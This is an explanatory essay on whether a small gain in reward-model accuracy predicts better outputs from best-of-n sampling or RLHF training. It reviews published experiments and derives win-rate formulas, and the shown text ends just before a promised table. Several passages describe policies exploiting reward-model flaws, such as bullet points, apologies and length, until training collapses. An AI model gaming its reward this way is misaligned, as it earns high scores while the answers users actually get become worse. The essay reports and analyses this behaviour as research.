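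Across all nine reward models, the correlation between accuracy and arena score is 0.71, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the arena scores better than the other measures they computed from the votes. One of those measures, how closely a reward model's ranking of language models matches the voters' ranking, can be misleading. The Skywork model based on Gemma ranked the 20 language models in the PPE data almost exactly as the voters did, because its errors on single pairs averaged out over many answers. But its accuracy on single pairs was the lowest of the nine, and the policy trained with it was no better than the untrained model.

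The higher correlation of 0.80 for the reward models' weaker prompt categories is probably an overestimate. Frick and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of measures and categories on only nine reward models, so the best result is probably partly due to luck.

RewardBench did much worse. Among these nine models, a higher RewardBench rank tended to go with a lower arena score. But Frick and colleagues had deliberately chosen high-scoring models, which left only a narrow range of RewardBench scores to compare. The experiment therefore shows only that RewardBench didn't help in choosing among these models. It may still separate good reward models from bad ones.

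PPE's advantage came partly from using votes by Chatbot Arena visitors for both the test and the outcome. The same site also supplied 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts. When Frick's group adjusted the arena scores for style, such as length and formatting, the correlations with human-vote accuracy fell slightly. HH accuracy is not measured on Chatbot Arena votes, so it would probably predict them less well.

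Each reward model produced only one policy, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance in training. Unlike PPO, DPO also never lets the policy explore answers that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other base models and training algorithms.

### Best-of-16 and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues, the RewardBench 2 team, measured output quality with standard tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. They drew 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had no preference training. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average test result of the answers it picked was 0.87.

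This is the strongest evidence that accuracy matters, but it comes from favourable conditions. The team had also tried stronger models as the source of answers, but too many of their 16 answers were correct, which left a good reward model little chance to stand out and made the signal much weaker. The 0.87 therefore probably overstates how much a better reward model would help a team with a strong policy.

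Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The results, averaged over nine tests, were very different. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a published version trained with DPO scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Tulu, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 76.2–85.9 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
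| Based on Tulu, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 21.9–67.9 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Based on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 87.1–88.3 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 88.6–89.3 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, RewardBench 2 scores differ by almost 19 points, but the PPO results differ by only 1.2. The reward model with the lowest score in this group, 49.8, led to a slightly better policy than the one with the highest. Very bad reward models did harm the policy, but above a certain level, higher accuracy made no visible difference.

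The three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they hardly improved the policy in PPO. The one with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6, raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu come from the same base model and differ only in their later training, so even a fairly small difference in lineage seems to have mattered. Changing the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point didn't close the gap. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse, but by a smaller amount.

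The five mismatched reward models have the five highest scores on the original RewardBench, so anyone using that benchmark to choose among the 14 reasonable reward models would have picked one of the five that gave the worst policies. Such mismatches might explain some of the negative correlation that Frick and colleagues found, but not all of their results. InternLM2-7B did well even though it comes from a different family than their Llama policy, and the Skywork model based on Llama did not do well.

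If the team in the running example kept the same base model and training prompts, this effect does not apply. If it gained the two points by switching to another base model, PPO may produce a worse policy than before. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a top reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

The results in the first row may be flat because all nine policies learned about as much as this starting model could from these prompts. They all ended up close to the DPO version's 60.3. A harder set of prompts or a stronger policy might have revealed differences. The team also reported the best intermediate version of each policy across several settings, so the results don't show whether any reward model's policy improved at first and then collapsed.

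### Large gains that didn't help

Some experiments have found that a more accurate reward model can give worse results. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best language models came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. The reward models were based on Longformer, an older and much smaller kind of language model, so the result shows that this can happen but not how common it is today.

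More recent work with larger models suggests that the benefit levels off. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, found that once a reward model scored above 90 on RewardBench, further gains didn't necessarily improve the trained policy's score on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges answers to difficult user prompts. Small benefits would have been hard to detect, though. ArenaHard scores in the same report fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points after a training stage on mathematics, and the report attributes most such changes to variation in the tests and in which version of the model was kept.

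*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference between two almost equally accurate generative reward models, which write an assessment of two answers before naming the better one. The models were Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, and RRM-32B, which its developers had trained specifically for this task.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (human preferences) | 74.1% | 74.7% |
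| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choice for the wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Effect on the policy | improved | collapsed |

Lai and colleagues used each of the two reward models to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but with RRM-32B the policy's average score on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following fell sharply.

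To find out why, they had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reward models' written assessments with reference explanations. For example, if an answer was better because it showed sympathy but the reward model preferred it for its bullet points, the choice counted as right for the wrong reason. On HelpSteer3, this happened in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices. A policy trained with such a reward model can earn high rewards by adding bullet points, so this is a plausible explanation, but it rests on one training run per reward model. Gemini also wrote the reference explanations for most of the test data, so the results partly reflect agreement with Gemini.

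They also trained generative reward models. Ordinary training, which rewarded only the right choice, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but its accuracy on HelpSteer3 stayed at 72.9%. The policies trained with the two versions scored 58.1 and 57.6, so the 6.5-point gain on RewardBench 2 did not improve the policy.

Across all the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated only weakly with the policies' average scores, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. The collapse with RRM-32B seems to explain most of this weakness. The published figures for the other six reward models give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81. Six models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the difference suggests that accuracy predicted ordinary results reasonably well but did not predict the collapse.

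*Personalized RewardBench* reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, and presents them as evidence that its scores predict a reward model's usefulness well. Two older personalised tests reached at most 0.14. But all these coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were compared. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant, so these results don't show that any of the three tests predicts best-of-16 or PPO performance. The policy also had only half a billion parameters, and a language model scored its answers using the same personal criteria from which the benchmark was built, which gave the new benchmark an advantage over the other two.

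### Why a high correlation says little about a two-point gap

A correlation depends on how widely the models are spread, as Malik's PPO experiment shows. For the 12 reward models that matched the policy in lineage and prompts, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result is 0.88. Without the three deliberately bad models, it is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. The high correlation came almost entirely from the contrast between the bad models and the usable ones, which doesn't help a team choose between two usable models.

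The same thing happens even when accuracy matters equally along the whole scale. Suppose the results follow a straight line with a constant amount of scatter, and the correlation over a wide range of models is $r$. In a group whose accuracies have only $u$ times the original standard deviation, the correlation is

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

For $r = 0.87$, as in the best-of-16 experiment, and a group of reward models with a tenth of the original spread in accuracy, this gives a correlation of 0.17. An extra point of accuracy still predicts the same average improvement in the outputs, but the scatter around that trend hasn't shrunk, so it now accounts for most of the variation in output quality.

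For a choice between two reward models, it is more useful to calculate how often the more accurate one gives the better result. If each point of accuracy improves the result by $b$ on average, and results scatter around the line with a standard deviation of $s$, the probability is

$$P(\text{better result}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b \times \text{gap in accuracy}}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both results scatter.

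A straight line fitted to the nine reward models in Frick's experiment rises about 4.1 arena points per point of accuracy, with a scatter of about 13 arena points around the line. A two-point gain in accuracy would bring about 8 arena points on average, or a win rate of 51%. With that gap, the more accurate reward model would produce the better policy about 67% of the time.

Comparing individual pairs gives much the same result. Fifteen pairs of reward models in the table of arena scores differ by one to three points in accuracy. In 11 of them, the more accurate model produced the higher-scoring policy, but in three of those 11 the lead was only one to four arena points, well within the error.

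Estimating how often a small lead predicts a better best-of-16 result requires the standard deviation of the 113 RewardBench 2 scores. If it was 10 points, a reward model with a two-point lead would give the better result about 60% of the time. The correlation of 0.87 is a poor guide to leads this small because many of the models compared are 10 or 20 points apart.

These probabilities describe reward models from different developers or with different training. The team's old and new models may have more in common, such as the base model and most of the training data. If so, many of the other influences on the result cancel out, and the more accurate model might win more than 67% of the time. But the nine matched reward models in Malik's experiment also had much in common, and their accuracy still didn't predict the PPO results. Whether accuracy predicts the result for the team's models probably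 depends on whether the policy still has room to improve and on where the new model's extra correct pairs come from.

The team can therefore treat the two-point gain as weak evidence for the new model. That may be enough reason to switch if switching takes no extra money or work and the base model and prompts haven't changed. It doesn't justify claiming that users will get better answers, because the expected win rate is 51% to 53%, and a collapse like the one with RRM-32B would far outweigh that advantage.

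*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes a measure of reward-model accuracy that gives less weight to mistakes that do little harm in policy-gradient training. Across several datasets and model families, this measure usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

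## Why reward models of equal accuracy train different models

A policy-gradient algorithm uses the values of a reward model's scores, not just their order, and only for answers that the policy writes. Two equally accurate reward models can therefore change a policy in different ways, or at very different speeds.

### Scores that are too close together

Suppose a policy can give only a few answers to a prompt and has a separate adjustable weight for each. Policy-gradient training changes the weight of answer $y$ at the rate

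$$\text{push}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives this answer, $r(y)$ is its reward score and $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Answers that score above the average gain weight, and the others lose it. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, every push is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even when the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

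*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this spread with the reward variance:

$$\text{Var} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)^2$$

It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. In the following invented example, the policy gives three answers to the egg question with equal probability:

| Answer | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
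|---|---|---|---|
| "Six minutes, then cold water" | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| "Until the white has set" | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| "One hour" | −0.9 | −0.09 | −0.9 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.006 | 0.62 |

At the start of training, model B raises the policy's average true quality 9.5 times as fast as model A, because it heavily penalizes the one-hour answer. But the policy ends up giving the second-best answer with model B, while it slowly approaches the best one with model A. Low variance in the rewards slows training, and ranking errors limit how good the policy can become.

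The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\text{Var}$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to gains in true quality as well as in the reward model's own scores. Since it is only a lower bound, high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

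Multiplying model A's scores by ten would solve the problem in this small example. In practice, the algorithm estimates each push from a few sampled answers, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in the estimates. In the paper's preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the trends. A reward model may also use most of its range to separate answers that the policy never writes. Its scores would then be well spread on a benchmark but close together in training.

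For the main experiment, the researchers used ArmoRM as the gold reward model and trained five reward models on its preferences. The training sets differed in the share of answer pairs that came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The researchers also made a flattened copy of the gold model, which ranks all answers in the same order but gives them more similar scores. The table shows five of these seven reward models, after their scores were rescaled to a common range.

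| Reward model | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold model | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| Flattened gold model | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The flattened model raised the policy's gold score much more slowly than reward models that ordered only about two thirds of the policy's answer pairs correctly. For roughly the first two passes through the prompts, training with one of the less accurate models worked better than training with the gold model. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

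After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. Its correlation with an average of the two was highest, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, which deliberately includes a perfectly accurate reward model that trains the policy slowly.

The researchers still find that accuracy matters. More accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit, and in these experiments the policies trained with them typically reached a given gold score with a smaller change. In best-of-n selection, the spread of the scores doesn't matter, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

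### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback is 13 points more accurate on UltraFeedback pairs than the one trained only on the policy's answers, but seven points less accurate on the policy's answers. A team that tested both on a public benchmark would probably choose the wrong one, because in these experiments reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own trained poor policies and tended to be exploited.

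Wen and colleagues found no such advantage, perhaps because their reward models differed only in their flipped training labels, and flipping labels lowers both kinds of accuracy together. On-policy accuracy should matter more when the reward models are trained on different kinds of answers.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. In a second experiment, the Princeton group trained several small Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in gold score.

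### Which errors do harm

The push formula also shows that some ranking errors hardly matter. If a bad answer scores slightly higher than a mediocre one but both score below the policy's average, training pushes both down. An error on an answer the policy almost never writes also has little effect at first, because the push is proportional to the answer's probability.

Some errors can even speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* simulates a policy that gives the best answer 5% of the time, a mediocre answer 50% of the time and bad answers otherwise. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is zero. Training pushes the policy toward an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average. This push is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre one. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost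 every time, and it stays there for a long while because it rarely tries the best one. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average falls to −0.9, the mediocre answer becomes less likely, and the policy moves straight to the best one. By the same mechanism, moderately overrating a bad answer is harmful if that answer is common, even when it still scores below the best answer.

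The paper's harm-aware accuracy applies part of this analysis. For pairs of answers it is

$$\text{harm-aware accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\, r_i(\text{rejected}) < \max\big\{ r_i(\text{chosen}),\; \bar{r}_i \big\} \Big]$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the average score of ten answers that the policy gives to prompt $i$. Suppose the chosen answer scores −0.5, the rejected one −0.2, and the policy averages 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this pair as wrong, but harm-aware accuracy excuses it. A second version gives more weight to pairs whose answers the policy is likely to write.

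To test these measures, the researchers trained four policies of one to three billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 for every version, and some were negative. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts predicted the gains much worse than accuracy on the training prompts did.

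Two of the 13 reward models make a clear comparison because they were almost equally accurate. On 500 training prompts, InternLM2-1.8B was right on 82.8% of the pairs and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B on 82.6%, a difference of one pair. The win rates in the table compare each trained policy with its own starting version, as judged by a GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 model.

| Policy | Change in gold score, InternLM2 | Win rate, InternLM2 | Change in gold score, Skywork | Win rate, Skywork |
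|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 | 70% | +0.27 | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | 1% | +0.39 | 70% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 | 63% | +0.24 | 62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | 19% | +2.20 | 95% |

InternLM2 ruined two of the policies, yet it raised OLMo's gold score more than any of the other 12 reward models did. The gold scores are averages over three runs, so these results don't come from one unlucky run. Harm-aware accuracy didn't predict the failure for the smaller Llama policy, where InternLM2 scored 85.0% and Skywork 85.2%. InternLM2 scored much lower than Skywork on RewardBench 2 (39.0 against 68.2), but a low score on that benchmark doesn't reliably predict a bad policy, since RM-Gemma-2B scored only 30.6 and trained some of the better ones.

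The GPT judge confirmed the general picture. The published win rates give these rank correlations with accuracy:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.44 | 0.44 |

None of these rank correlations is significant, because with 13 reward models a correlation must reach about 0.56. The harm-aware version was clearly better for only one policy. For the larger Llama policy, the most accurate reward model produced the lowest win rate (65%) and the least accurate one produced the highest (77%).

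### Overoptimisation

In overoptimisation, a policy's reward score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with six billion parameters as the gold model to label 100,000 answer pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them for best-of-n and PPO.

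They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{new}}(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y))$ over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

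Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so a reward model with the same $\alpha$ as another but half the $\beta$ has a peak twice as high, at twice the distance. The researchers found the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

They attribute $\beta$ mainly to errors on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. Random noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the reward score, but under their assumptions it couldn't make the gold score fall. An accuracy test on ordinary answers probably reflects $\alpha$ more than $\beta$, so it may not show how soon a reward model will fail when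 a policy is optimized against it.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence to the contrary. They suspected that reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data, and their results with best-of-1,000 sampling gave this some support. But their reward models shared an architecture and a source of labels, so they probably made more similar errors than reward models from different developers do.

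A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a mostly accurate reward model can fail. A policy gives a good answer (quality 0.9) and a fair one (0.6) 49% of the time each, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If we draw pairs of different answers from this policy, the reward model orders 92% of them correctly. Best-of-n then gives:

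| Answers per prompt | Average reward score | Average true quality | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 | 28% |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 | 73% |
| 256 | 0.640 | 0.403 | 99% |

The finding that errors on rare answers do little harm applies to a limited amount of policy-gradient training, which in this example would at first reinforce the good answer about 19 times as strongly as the bad one. Best-of-n, however, selects the bad answer as soon as it appears in a sample. The reward model therefore has to be right about rarer answers as selection gets stronger.

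Policies also find such errors in ordinary training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more, and the training run collapsed.

DPO trains on fixed pairs but has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4 win rates and found that DPO and related methods follow Gao's formula for PPO quite closely. Smaller models also exaggerated simple features such as length more than larger ones did.

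More preference data delays overoptimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference pairs and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $\log M$ is the smaller term, letting the policy diverge further does not improve performance, and doubling the dataset adds only a constant to $\log M$.

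### Errors among the highest scores

Two reward models can have the same accuracy but make their errors at opposite ends of the quality scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out what this does to a policy. They start from the standard result that training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy (a different $\beta$ from Gao's) leads to

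$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

They then assume that the scores of the starting policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, 63% of the trained policy's answers score above 0.9, and less than 1% score below 0.5.

Now take one reward model that ranks the better half of the answers in reverse order and another that does the same to the worse half. Each gets a quarter of all random pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 75%, and both move the policy equally far from its starting point. The formula in *Chasing the Tail* gives the following win rates against the starting policy:

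| Penalty $\beta$ | Perfect ranking | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Under light optimisation, all three reward models give similar results. As the penalty weakens, errors in the worse half stop mattering, while those in the better half cause overoptimisation, in which the true reward rises and then falls. Real errors are less extreme than a complete reversal, but the exponential weighting applies to them too.

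Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea with rewards based on checklists. GPT-4.1 wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria an answer met. They then had GPT-4.1 refine the criteria by comparing pairs of answers from either a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a stronger one (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

| Answers used to refine the criteria | Accuracy on better answers | Accuracy on worse answers | Win rate of the trained policy |
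|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% |
| One pair from the weaker model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% |
| One pair from the stronger model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% |

The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family as the policy. Accuracy can fall below 50% because a tie counts as an error. The most informative comparison is between the two middle rows, where the stronger model's pair gave lower accuracy than the weaker model's pair on worse answers but higher accuracy on better ones, and it improved the policy more. GPT-4.1 also chose the winners, so the experiment shows how well each checklist captured GPT-4.1's preferences rather than people's.

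### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Accuracy also failed to reveal a weakness in RRM-32B, the reward model Lai and colleagues used to train the policy that collapsed. During training, RRM-32B compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from another model and gave +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. The policy could therefore win just by adding bullet points if RRM-32B favoured them. On a test set, the same preference doesn't lower accuracy as long as the better answer also has the bullet points.

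Lai and colleagues therefore propose counting a choice as correct only if the reasons for it are also right. On HelpSteer3, where the two models are almost equally accurate, Qwen3-14B scores 44.5% on this stricter measure and RRM-32B 30.6%. The stricter score correlated with the trained policies' results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, far more strongly than accuracy did. Much of this advantage comes from the collapsed run. Without that run, the correlations calculated from the published figures are 0.81 to 0.92, not far above those for accuracy.

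Training a reward model only for accuracy can worsen the reasons it gives for its choices. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 by 1.4 points, about the size of gain that papers report, but the share of its correct choices with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai's group rewarded the model only for correct choices with correct reasons, that share fell to 29.2%. The policy trained with this reward model averaged 61.7 on the study's tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the accuracy-only model.

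The method requires a reward model that writes out its reasons, but an ordinary one returns only a number. The written reasons may also not be what decided the choice. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether the reasons matched, and Lai's group compared its verdicts with human ones on only 53 examples, though agreement was high (F1 of 0.90).

### Cheap measurements before training

The team with the 0.70 and 0.72 models can check for several of these problems without training a policy. It can use its own policy to sample 16 answers to each of a few thousand typical prompts, then score them all with both reward models.

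The team can measure reward variance without labels. It first divides each model's scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of answers, such as the HH test answers, then computes the variance within each prompt and averages over prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's own answers would make the variance 1 for every model and hide the difference between models. If the new model's variance is much lower, training with it will probably be slower, although best-of-n results won't change.

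To measure on-policy accuracy, the team picks two random answers per prompt and has raters choose the better one. Raters only need to see the pairs that the two reward models order differently. If that is 12% of the pairs, as on HH, detecting a two-point gain takes 2,350 pairs but only about 280 judgements. Both reward models will probably be less accurate than on HH, because answers from a single policy tend to resemble each other.

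The team should repeat the comparison with pairs of high-scoring answers, for instance those that either model ranks in its top four of 16. These pairs are harder to judge, so they need more careful raters. Good answers are easier to get from a stronger model, but using them would again test the reward models on text that the policy doesn't write. If the new model's lead disappears among the top answers, the new model will probably do little to improve best-of-16 results.

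## Comparing the outputs directly

The team can also use the 16 answers it has already sampled and scored for each prompt to compare the two reward models head to head. For each prompt, an independent rater chooses between the new model's highest-scoring answer and the other model's. The new model's win rate is the share of prompts where the rater prefers its answer, with ties counted as half.

### Choosing the use that matters

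The test should match how the team will use the reward model. If the product will use best-of-16, the test should too. If the team wants to train a policy, only training runs can show whether the accuracy gain matters, but best-of-n is still a good first step because it takes little compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO took about two days on eight A100 processors, twice as long as training the reward model.

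Different uses of the same preference data can give quite different results. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) tested several methods on HH with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4 compared the outputs with the preferred answers in the dataset. The starting policy won 46.2% of the comparisons, PPO 45.5%, best-of-n 49.0% and DPO 51.5%. On summaries of Reddit posts, PPO raised the win rate from 48.5% to 57.3%. Testing the HH reward model only with PPO would have made it look useless, although it picked slightly better answers in best-of-n.

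A reward model that does well in best-of-n can still do badly in PPO, as the models with the wrong lineage did in the experiments by Malik and colleagues. But if the new model picks worse answers than the old one from the policy's own samples, the team has little reason to train a policy with it.

### Keeping everything else equal

Both reward models should choose from the same pool of answers, so that a lucky sample helps both. When they pick the same answer, the result is a tie and needs no judging.

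The prompts should come from the intended use and must not appear in the training data of either reward model. The sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, should be the one used in the product. At a very low temperature, the 16 answers are nearly identical, so even a perfect reward model has little to choose from. Sampling the same number of answers per prompt for both reward models keeps the two resulting policies at about the same distance from the starting policy.

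Comparing the two picks with each other is better than comparing each with a common opponent. *RRM* (2024), for example, reports a gain of 3.54 points on RewardBench and gives each trained policy's win rate against GPT-4. Using a common opponent makes results from different papers comparable, but it is an inefficient way to compare two reward models because the difference between two win rates contains the noise of both.

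### Why neither reward model can be the judge

Suppose the old and new models pick different answers from a shared pool. Each model picks the answer it scores highest, so whichever model is used as the judge would win every such comparison.

The problem is just as serious after training, when each policy writes its own answers, though it is less obvious. PPO trains the policy to produce answers that its reward model scores highly, including those the reward model overrates. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work for judging outputs with the reward model that the policy had been optimised for. They used two other judges, GPT-4 and a small preference model trained only on the test split of the human data, which their reward models had not seen.

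A larger reward model can share the biases of the smaller ones it checks. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) used a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on the same preference data as the small reward models it was checking. If the labels favour long answers, all of these models will probably have learned to favour them, and the gold scores won't reveal the mistake.

### From accuracy to win rate

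The link between accuracy and win rate is exact for pools of two. With two answers per prompt, picking the higher-scoring one is the same task as ordering a preference pair. The new model wins when only it picks the better answer and loses when only the old model does. If $a$ is accuracy on the policy's own answers, then

$$\text{wins} - \text{losses} = a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \text{win rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}}{2}$$

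A two-point gain in accuracy gives a win rate of 51%, assuming only that one answer in each pair is better and that the rater recognises it.

Larger pools require a model of how scores relate to quality, such as the normal model that Wen and colleagues used. In that model, accuracies of 0.70 and 0.72 correspond to correlations $\rho$ of 0.588 and 0.637 between score and quality.

Let $m_n$ be the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws and $v_n$ its variance. The pick from a pool of $n$ has an average quality of $\rho\, m_n$ and a variance of $1 - \rho^2(1 - v_n)$. If each model chooses from its own pool,

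$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_n\,(\rho_{\text{new}} - \rho_{\text{old}})}{\sqrt{2 - (1 - v_n)(\rho_{\text{old}}^2 + \rho_{\text{new}}^2)}}\right)$$

For 16 answers, $m_n$ is 1.77 and $v_n$ is 0.295, so the win rate is $\Phi(0.088/1.21)$, or about 53%. With a shared pool, the win rate is nearly the same, but many comparisons are ties.

Under the same model, the old reward model would pick answers as good on average as the new one's if it had about 22 to choose from instead of 16. If the new reward model is much larger and slower, keeping the old one and sampling six more answers may take less computing power.

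These figures assume that the two-point gain on HH carries over to the policy's own answers, and that a reward model's errors are random and equally common among good and bad answers. If the new model's accuracy improved more on those answers than on HH, the win rate will be higher than 53%.

### How many judgements

The formula for the number of test pairs, $7.85\,d/\delta^2$, also works here if $d$ is the share of prompts with a winner and $\delta$ is the share of wins minus the share of losses. If every comparison has a winner, the team would need $7.85/0.02^2$, or about 19,600, independent judgements to detect a win rate of 51%. With a shared pool of two answers, the test is the same as for on-policy accuracy, so about 280 judgements from 2,350 prompts are enough.

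The next table extends the calculation to larger pools. The calculation uses accuracies of 0.70 and 0.72, models that order 12% of random pairs differently, and a rater who makes no mistakes. The shared-pool figures for pools of more than two answers are approximate.

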